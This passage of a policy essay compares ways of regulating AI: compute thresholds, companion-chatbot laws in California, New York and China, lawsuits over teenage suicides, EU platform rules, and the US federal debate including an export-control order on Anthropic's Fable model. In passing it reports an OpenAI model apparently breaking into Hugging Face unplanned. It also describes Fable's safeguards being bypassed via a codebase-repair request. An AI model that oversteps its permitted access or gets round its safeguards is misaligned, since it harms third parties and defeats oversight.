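SB 27, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced the same day, would regulate the company much more directly. It would limit the share of a developer's computing power that goes to AI research, require minimum spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models for AI research. A regulator can't calculate that share by examining one model, because it depends on how the company uses all its chips.

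## The case for regulating products, uses and reach

The share of a company's chips that goes to AI research does not show who uses its products, or for what. Suppose a small firm downloads an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, and turns it into a virtual girlfriend with 150,000 monthly users, some of them 13 years old. Training that model took about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below even the 10^23 that the European Commission uses as a rough indicator of a general-purpose model, and the firm earns far too little to count as a large developer. If the chatbot encourages a 13-year-old to hurt himself, no one would have had a duty to prevent it under any of the thresholds discussed so far.

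People who want to regulate products argue that a product does harm in a particular setting, so the rules should depend on what it is for, who uses it and how many users it has, regardless of the size of the model inside.

### Why the model may be the wrong target

Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023) made this argument in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. Under the draft that national governments agreed on in December 2022, the Act's high-risk duties would have applied to any general-purpose system that someone might use for a high-risk purpose. A language model can rank job applicants or draft letters to hospital patients, so its developer would have had to manage the risks of all such uses, including those no customer ever tried. Hacker and colleagues considered this prohibitive and unnecessary.

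They wanted most duties to fall on those who put a model to use. In one of their examples, a sportswear company has a model adapted to design clothes. In another, a parent asks a chatbot for a funny birthday invitation. Neither use calls for an assessment of bias in hiring, even if the same model could also be used for hiring. They made an exception for discrimination law, which they thought could also apply to developers, because a model often picks up its biases from the training data.

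Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, explain why generative models are harder to regulate as a group than older AI. Software that scores loan applicants or screens tenants makes decisions about people, so one set of rules on fairness and explanation can cover most of it. The dangers of a generative model vary with its use: it may put unsuitable content in a children's story, invent facts in a legal document or introduce security flaws into computer code. These uses share only the model's technical properties, such as its training compute. A law that covers them all therefore tends to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

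They have the same complaint about tests of what a model can do. Customers fine-tune a model, give it instructions and put it in front of particular users, and it can then behave very differently from how it did in a test.

Wang and Barocas also warn that companies can get around rules that rely on technical definitions. EU law on genetically modified crops covered plants altered with recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to causing random mutations with radiation and chemicals, a method that may be just as risky. The comparison only partly applies to compute thresholds, because the seed producers still got crops they could sell, whereas a developer that cuts its training compute usually gets a weaker model.

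### Rules for one kind of product

California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, took effect in January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots used only for customer service, as well as many video-game characters and voice assistants. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, covers systems designed to simulate a lasting relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters.

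| | California, SB 243 as enacted | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users that they are talking to AI | Anyone who could reasonably mistake it for a person; every three hours for users known to be minors | All users, at the start and at least every three hours |
| Users who express suicidal thoughts | A published protocol, including referral to crisis services | A protocol, including referral to crisis services |
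| Extra protection for minors | Measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions | None |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

Neither law has a threshold for compute, revenue or users, so the virtual girlfriend would be covered from its first customer. It is less clear how far the laws apply to general assistants. California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, and ChatGPT can provide companionship. New York's depends on what the maker designed the chatbot to do, so a company could argue that its assistant is designed for work. That argument is less convincing if the assistant remembers a user's divorce and asks how he is coping.

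The duties are light. A reminder every three hours that users are talking to software may achieve little, because people can know this and still become dependent on it. It is also too early to measure the effects. In California, operators must start reporting to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention in July 2027, and their reports must include how many times they referred users to crisis services.

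About two weeks after Newsom signed SB 243, the companion service Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Neither law required it to go that far. Bereaved parents were also suing the company at the time, and their lawsuits may have influenced the decision more than the laws did.

### Lawsuits and consumer protection

Parents can sue over harm from companion chatbots under existing law, without waiting for a legislature to define the product. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to the service's characters. Her claims included defective design, failure to warn, and negligence. The first two can be brought under strict product liability, which requires a claimant to prove that a defect caused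 the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

Character.AI argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept that argument at that early stage. She allowed the product liability claims to continue where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the possible maker of a component.

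The rules on liability for components matter to every company whose model ends up in someone else's product. Wang and Barocas explain that the supplier of a component is normally liable only if the component was itself defective, if combining it with the product made it defective, or if the supplier played a substantial part in combining them. A court can usually examine a faulty brake separately from the car, but fine-tuning alters the model itself, so it is hard to tell afterwards whether the developer or the customer introduced the fault.

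In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. A settlement may be the best result for a family, but it sets no precedent for later cases.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They too alleged defective design, failure to warn and negligence, and added a claim under the state's unfair competition law. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT the following month. In November it denied causing Adam's death, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards in breach of the terms of use. Seven more lawsuits against the company followed that month, some over deaths and others over psychological harm.

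To win such a case, the claimant has to show what would probably have happened with a safer chatbot, which is very hard when the user was a teenager already in distress.

A successful claimant also needs a defendant that can pay. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 (Futurism, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). The company said a buyer won its platform at auction in early December with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Anyone with an unpaid claim against the company has to compete with its other creditors for what is left.

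The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act without waiting for a victim to sue. In September 2025 it opened an inquiry into seven chatbot companies. Zhang (张, 2026), in the Chinese legal commentary *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*, links the inquiry directly to a series of teenage suicides. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had also subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation begun that summer. CBS News (2026), in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

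The FTC is using its general power over unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, for instance by advertising a safeguard that doesn't exist. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Neither test depends on the size of the model. But both are about consumers, so they suit a false promise to ChatGPT's users better than the break-in at Hugging Face, where the victim was another technology company. Anthropic has said the investigation could lead to significant costs and to changes in how it designs its models.

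### What 45 million users trigger in Europe

The Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million monthly users is about a tenth of the EU's population. The Commission has to adjust the figure if the population rises or falls by 5 percent or more. Companies must publish their user numbers every six months, so they should know when they are approaching the threshold.

ChatGPT's search function, which the Commission designated in August, has about three and a half times as many users as the threshold requires. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. Besides assessing and reducing systemic risks, OpenAI will have to do the following, according to Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*:

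- submit to an independent audit every year, by an auditor that it selects itself;
- give approved outside researchers access to internal data;
- offer at least one way of recommending content that doesn't rely on profiling the user;
- publish a searchable archive of the advertisements it carries;
- report twice a year on how it moderates content.

Access for researchers may prove the most valuable of these. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the group AlgorithmWatch is already using it to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Researchers could also ask OpenAI for data on how ChatGPT chooses its sources or whether it harms users' mental health.

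The designation may not cover all of ChatGPT. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) describes it as covering the part that retrieves information but not the part that talks. The Commission made a similar split when it designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its private messages. But OpenAI must also assess the risks of systems "related" to the search engine, and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function might qualify. If it doesn't, a teenager's conversation with ChatGPT about his depression could fall outside the rules until ChatGPT searches the web.

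Classifying ChatGPT as a platform would have caused a different problem. As Stan explains, platforms are generally not liable for illegal material their users post if they don't know about it and remove it promptly once they do. ChatGPT writes its own answers, so there would be little reason to give OpenAI the same protection.

Hacker and colleagues argued in 2023 that the Digital Services Act did not apply to generative models, and called this a dangerous loophole. They wanted developers to act on reports of harmful output, giving priority to reports from trusted organisations. The designation closes part of that gap, but only for the one chatbot that has passed the Act's user threshold for search engines.

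User numbers are a sensible trigger for rules on harm to elections or public debate, where the damage depends on how many people a service can influence at once. They work less well for harm to individual users, because a small service can be much more dangerous per person. If a service with 50 million users seriously harms one in a million of them each year, it harms 50 people. A companion app with 2 million users that seriously harms one in 10,000 each year harms 200 people, but is far below the EU's threshold.

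### China's filings and its rules for companions

China's threshold for companion chatbots is 450 times lower, and it adds to earlier rules for generative AI services in general. Those rules, available in English as AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), took effect in August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Article 17 requires any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities.

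This trigger depends on whether a service might affect public opinion, not on a numerical threshold, so an official could apply it to almost any popular chatbot. The duties serve political control as well as safety, since the first is to uphold "Core Socialist Values". A democracy could require companies to file products before launch without adopting that duty, but a trigger based on public opinion would be open to abuse anywhere.

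The system handles the supply chain practically. A company that offers its own model files with the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. One that connects its app to a model already on file registers with a local office and must show users the model's name and filing number. The regulator's notice for September and October, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), lists 133 new filings and 224 new registrations. By October 31 the totals were 1,245 filings and 955 registrations. That is far more products to supervise than the tens of models expected to cross the EU's compute threshold.

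Five Chinese agencies issued the rules on human-like chatbots in April 2026, and they took effect on July 15. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that they cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating in order to provide continuing emotional interaction. The provider must assess the service's safety and send a report to the provincial regulator in any of these situations:

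- it launches the service or adds such features to an existing one;
- new technology changes the service significantly;
- the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users;
- the service may pose a security risk to the nation or the public interest;
- the authorities specify some other reason.

User numbers are therefore only one of five triggers for an assessment, and the provider should already have assessed the service before it reaches the threshold. The virtual girlfriend would need an assessment at launch and another when it passed 100,000 monthly users. The report has to cover matters such as the users' ages, how long they spend on the service and how the provider recognises someone in crisis.

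The duties go well beyond those in California and New York. Providers may not flatter users so much that they become dependent, or offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. If a user is clearly about to attempt suicide, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Article 18 in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation of the full text, requires reminders for anyone after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' summary suggests that these reminders are only for people who show signs of dependence.

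The fines are small, with a maximum of 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. Losing access to customers is a bigger threat, because the authorities can order a company to stop the service, and app stores must check that the service has completed its assessment and filings before they list it.

The rules exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants and education, unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. Zhang doubts that sorting services by type can work when a general chatbot such as ChatGPT can also make people emotionally dependent. Only one of the 133 services filed in September and October offered human-like interaction. Perhaps few companies were launching companions, or many chatbots that people confide in were filed as something else. A rule based on how people use a chatbot would avoid this problem, but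 the provider would have to monitor private conversations to apply it.

### Models that nobody can recall

The main objection to regulating products and uses is that the rules take effect too late. If thieves copy a model's parameters, or the developer publishes them, no regulator can get every copy back. Rules for public services, or for services with many monthly users, would not cover someone who runs a downloaded model at home to plan a biological attack, and that person will not file a safety assessment. A court can award damages only after people have died, and the attacker probably couldn't pay them. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, before there was a product to regulate.

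Rules on products can apply before launch, as China's required assessment does. That assessment protects the product's users but does not prevent theft from the laboratory where the model was trained.

Wang and Barocas largely concede the point. They accept that acting after a catastrophic harm may be too late, and they compare AI with nuclear power, where governments regulate the materials and the plants. They would allow rules based on a model's technical properties on three conditions: rules on uses are demonstrably impractical for the risk, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of the technical rule outweigh its harms. Emotional dependence on chatbots fails the first condition, because three governments have already written workable rules for companion services. Help with biological weapons could well meet the first two, but the third depends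 on how heavy the duties are.

They also recommend looking for barriers elsewhere in the chain of events that leads to harm. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials and equipment as well as advice, and controls on those work whichever model the person uses, even a stolen one. That is a good reason to strengthen them whatever governments decide about models. This approach helps much less against cyberattacks, because a hacker with a capable model needs little besides a computer.

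## The case against special rules for large models, and the debate in Washington

Opponents of special rules for large models want as few new restrictions as possible. President Trump gave their view in the opening lines of his June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, where he wrote that the United States leads the world in AI partly "because we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

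### The opponents' case

Opponents point out that people who use AI to commit crimes are already breaking the law. Trump's order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting AI-assisted hacking under existing statutes, including those on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud. Victims can also sue, and the FTC can pursue companies that deceive consumers. Opponents argue that a special law for large models would burden developers for what other people might do with those models.

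That argument is good for scams, which have a culprit and a victim, but much weaker for the break-in at Hugging Face. The computer-intrusion statute covers people who break in knowingly or intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have planned the attack. Existing law also relies on deterrence, which does little to stop an attacker who expects to die or never be caught.

The second argument is that special rules favour established companies, which can more easily afford to comply. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was bending regulation to its own advantage. He also blamed the company for a "regulatory frenzy" in the states that he said was damaging start-ups. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, because a safety report takes about as long to write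 for a small company as for a large one. An established company can therefore benefit from a rule that costs its smaller rivals proportionally more.

Opponents add that a developer releases one model for the whole country, so every new state law applies to the same product. So far the laws are very similar. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the leading bills in California, New York and Michigan shared several important features, and all three would have required big developers to publish safety protocols. A company that reports every incident within New York's 72-hour deadline will usually meet California's 15-day deadline too. The burden would be much heavier if states began to impose conflicting requirements.

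Another argument against special rules is that they could weaken America's lead over China. Trump told reporters in May, according to PBS, that America was ahead and that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". How much a rule threatens the lead depends on how long it delays a model's release. If the lead is only a few months, a three-month approval process could use up most of it, but publishing a safety framework doesn't delay release. Requiring developers to protect a model's parameters from theft may even help preserve the lead.

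### Paperwork is cheap and delay is not

Estimates of what frontier laws cost are scarce and rough. In 2025 Will Rinehart of AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, used several language models to estimate how many hours a company would need to comply with an early version of New York's RAISE Act. The estimates for the first year ranged from about 1,070 to 2,810 hours, or roughly $210,000 to $560,000 at an assumed $200 an hour.

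| Company's yearly revenue | First-year cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $2 million | 11–28% |
| $50 million | 0.4–1.1% |
| $500 million | 0.04–0.11% |

The first row shows why people who run start-ups worry. But a company with $2 million in revenue is exempt from the heavier duties in California and New York, which begin above $500 million, and it is very unlikely to have trained a model with 10^26 FLOP. Even if the true cost were ten times the highest estimate, a company at the $500 million line would spend about 1 percent of its revenue. Sacks's argument is therefore weak against the state laws as enacted. It would be stronger against a law without exemptions, such as the standards for "all AI companies" in California's November review.

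These figures leave out the cost of waiting. The large incumbent in the earlier example earns $3 billion a year from AI. If a new model would raise that by a fifth, delaying its release by 30 days would cost the company about $50 million, or some 90 times the highest estimate for the paperwork. Opponents therefore have a much stronger case against compulsory approval than against transparency.

### Resilience instead of restriction

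Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, also distrust restrictions on releasing models, but they want the government to do much more in other ways. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue for resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Nuclear non-proliferation has been enormously expensive, but governments could partly enforce it because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no such physical bottleneck. The main techniques are well known, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available abilities trail the frontier by a few months at most. To keep a dangerous ability out of circulation, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to capable ones, and then do the same for the next technology.

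Kapoor and Narayanan's best example comes from computer security. For years, programmers have had free tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to find flaws faster than any person could. Attackers could download these tools too, but defenders got more out of them because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the internet was less secure in its early years, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk now, and want to fund AI-assisted testing of those systems and rewards for people who report flaws. They also want better screening of synthetic biology orders to guard against biological attacks.

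Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, extended this into a wider programme and announced a non-profit organisation, STABL, to pursue it. Bommasani also co-wrote the California report on thresholds. All three consider AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes. They want to reform institutions as well as protect them. For instance, when someone objects that clinical trials will slow down any AI-designed drug, they ask whether regulators could speed up the trials. They think resilience is the most neglected defence against AI's risks and should become central, alongside other defences such as making models safer.

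This is a different position from Sacks's. Kapoor and Narayanan include transparency and audit requirements among the measures both sides of their debate can support. They also acknowledge that the main difficulty with resilience is that it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the federal government is not good at providing. A hospital that can't repair its software this year remains vulnerable, even if repairing it is the right policy. A delay of a few months helps slow defenders most, so the case for resilience also supports short delays before release. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, and regard voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time.

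### From overriding the states to testing the models

For most of 2025 the administration and its allies in Congress focused more on stopping state laws than on writing a federal one. That spring the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate's Byrd rule keeps provisions without a real budgetary purpose out of such bills, so the Commerce Committee tied the moratorium to federal funding. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* explained that states would have had to comply to receive money from a federal broadband programme. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

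In December 2025 Trump tried another approach, issuing an executive order on a national AI framework that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so he needed judges or Congress to do it. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the department has since joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

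In April 2026, Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which had hacking abilities beyond those of any earlier model. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how administration officials who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI then changed their tone. Trump planned to sign an executive order on May 21 but put it off. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) says the delay reportedly followed calls from Sacks, who had by then left his post, and other technology leaders. If the industry did weaken the order, it used its influence to get lighter rules, the reverse of what Sacks had accused Anthropic of doing.

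Under the narrower order that Trump signed on June 2, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. To build resilience, the order also sets up a clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws and aims to get defensive tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Under one clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing.

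### The Fable order

Ten days later the government imposed a licence requirement anyway, under a different law. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Mythos 5, offered to a smaller group of customers, was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. As Cyber Security News reported in *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*, Anthropic needed an export licence before sharing either model with any foreign national anywhere.

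That included foreigners inside the United States, even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company disabled both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the restriction the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The two sides describe the episode very differently. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that people could get around Fable's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic, and the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. Officials then spent about a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily before resorting to export controls. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior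 official who said the company's response to the problem had damaged the government's trust.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the letter gave no details of the security concern. As the company understood it, someone had got past the safeguards by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It added that testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a method that worked broadly. It argued that applying the government's standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

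The two accounts are compatible. A single narrow trick is poor evidence that a model is dangerous, but even thousands of hours of testing are limited evidence of safety when hundreds of millions of people have access. The dispute was about how well safeguards have to work, which no law or regulation had specified.

Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic had added safeguards that block some cybersecurity requests and send them to a weaker model instead. Lutnick credited two weeks of work to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). Without a published standard, outsiders can't judge whether the changes addressed the government's concerns or whether a competitor's model would have passed.

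Export law was also poorly suited to the job. It sorts people by nationality, so an order about hacking shut out American hospitals along with foreign spies. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is doubtful that the law covers a model like Fable at all, since the Commerce Department has said that potential access to technology is not a "release" of it. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

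Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. The Fable order did all three. The order is also a problem for opponents of regulation, because even without a statute the government intervened in the market, and companies could not know in advance what would get a model withdrawn. Anthropic itself wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models, through a transparent process set out in law.

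The order's one advantage was speed. The government acted three days after Fable's release, and a dangerous model could do a lot of damage during a long hearing. A good statute would therefore need an emergency power as well as a threshold, with a prompt review after the power is used.

### The bills before Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in early June. Its definitions resembled those in the state laws, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft covered frontier developers only if their revenue exceeded $50 million. The laboratory in the earlier example, which spends $2 billion a year and sells nothing, would have had no duties as a frontier developer. The draft was stricter than California's law on incidents, because an event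 could count as one even if it caused no harm.

The draft's fiercest critics objected to its override of state laws. The override would have lasted three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* explains that it could have displaced the three state frontier laws but would have left alone laws of general application and rules on companion chatbots. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier safety, but thought the override made it harmful on balance. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted by ArcaMax, wanted a national standard to "protect at least as much as it preempts".

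OpenAI, which favours a federal override, published its own proposal the same month. CAISI, the government's testing body, would check frontier models before release, private assessors would do the evaluations, and developers would be liable for severe harm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the check would be limited by CAISI's staff and tools. It adds that, with only about five frontier laboratories, the government might do the assessments faster and more independently than private assessors. OpenAI's proposal states liability as a single principle, so most of the work of turning it into a usable legal standard remains.

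Obernolte and Trahan turned part of their draft into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced with four colleagues on July 23 (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The act would have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill, notes that it would still have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

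In November Trahan released a revised version without Obernolte. The bill would make federal rules a floor, so states could go further, and it recognised self-improving AI as a new category of catastrophic risk (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). Two more proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, followed within weeks. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, who had published an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

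| Proposal | What brings a developer or model under it | Main check on a dangerous model | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Developing frontier models and earning more than $50 million; heavier duties above $500 million | The developer's own published safety framework | Overrides state rules on developing models for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, November version | Developing frontier models | Outside verification; the government can block a model | Stronger state laws stand |
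| MONITOR Act | Releasing an advanced model | Outside verification; no release without approval | Stronger state laws stand |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Deploying a frontier model, even inside the company | Government testing and standards; the commerce secretary can block release | Stronger state laws stand |

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call the disappearance of the override a remarkable shift. Without an override, the complaint about differing state laws remains unanswered, since a federal floor adds another set of rules to the states' own. They consider FRONTIER the least prescriptive of the three current bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR's licences would in effect write into law what the Trump administration already does. That would at least give companies a known procedure, though delays would do the most harm under this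 kind of rule.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let CAISI limit how fast developers' models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable when their models do unintended things to third parties, as OpenAI's did to Hugging Face. The argument about China is strongest against this bill, because American limits on capability growth would not bind Chinese laboratories. Most of the measures would take effect after 18 months, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

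The companies' lobbying does not fit the simple version of Sacks's charge well. In October, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating leaked to the press. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are now. A company trying to crush start-ups with red tape would presumably ask for stricter rules. But a weak federal law can also help an established company if it removes the pressure for a stronger one.

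Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January lapses, and its sponsors will have to start again in a Democratic-controlled Congress. Meanwhile, the White House has continued to act without a statute. In October it set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). The force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

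## Does training compute still show how capable a model is?

The state laws that Congress might override apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and the EU's upper tier starts at 10^25 FLOP. A compute threshold is useful only if nearly all models below it are less capable than those above it. If a company can train one of the world's best models with less compute than the threshold, the law will not cover that model, and lowering the threshold will help only until developers become more efficient again.

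Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the language model developer Cohere, is the best-known critic of the assumption. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Much of her evidence came from a public leaderboard, on which models with fewer than 13 billion parameters kept overtaking far larger ones. Cohere's own Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion. She attributed the smaller models' success to cleaner data and better training techniques. She also argued that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, and that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number.

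Her examples compare parameters rather than compute, though, and the models were released two years apart, BLOOM in 2022 and Aya 23 in 2024. Small models were clearly catching up with the large models of a few years earlier. But Transformer replied in 2024 that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute.

### Anthropic's disclosure

That reply is weaker now. On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including models that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. The figure includes training after pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026),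 a post on the forum LessWrong.

McCandlish gave no figures for individual models, and "most" allows for important exceptions. In a reply to the LessWrong post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most powerful models, may well have used more than 10^26. If so, the company's biggest training runs still produced its best models. But a regulator can no longer assume that a model below 10^26 is well behind the frontier. If Anthropic had kept every model below that threshold, it would not count as a frontier developer in California.

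Anthropic could easily have afforded bigger training runs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, renting the chips for a 10^26 FLOP run would cost about $70 million, or 0.7 percent of that quarter's spending. Most of the money presumably went on serving customers and running experiments. A threshold based on yearly spending would therefore easily cover Anthropic, regardless of how much it spent on any one model.

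According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, OpenAI's flagship model GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training, using a smaller model. Epoch expected GPT-6 to reverse this, so GPT-5 may have been an exception.

### How many models cross the lines

Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 might belong on it. Only xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26, have estimates above 10^26. When a developer publishes too little to calculate the compute directly, Epoch often infers it from benchmark scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Those estimates can't be used to test whether compute predicts capability, because Epoch derives them by assuming that it does.

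In April 2025 Kumar and Manning forecast how both counts would grow. The table gives their median for each year, with the 90 percent range in brackets.

| | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's list, to mid-2025 | 33 | 2 |
| Forecast for end of 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| Forecast for end of 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| Forecast for end of 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
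| Forecast for end of 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The number of models above 10^25 was roughly on course in mid-2025. Developers would have had to release at least one more model above 10^26 by December for that count to reach even the bottom of its range. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) made a similar projection, which Epoch AI summarised as around 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027.

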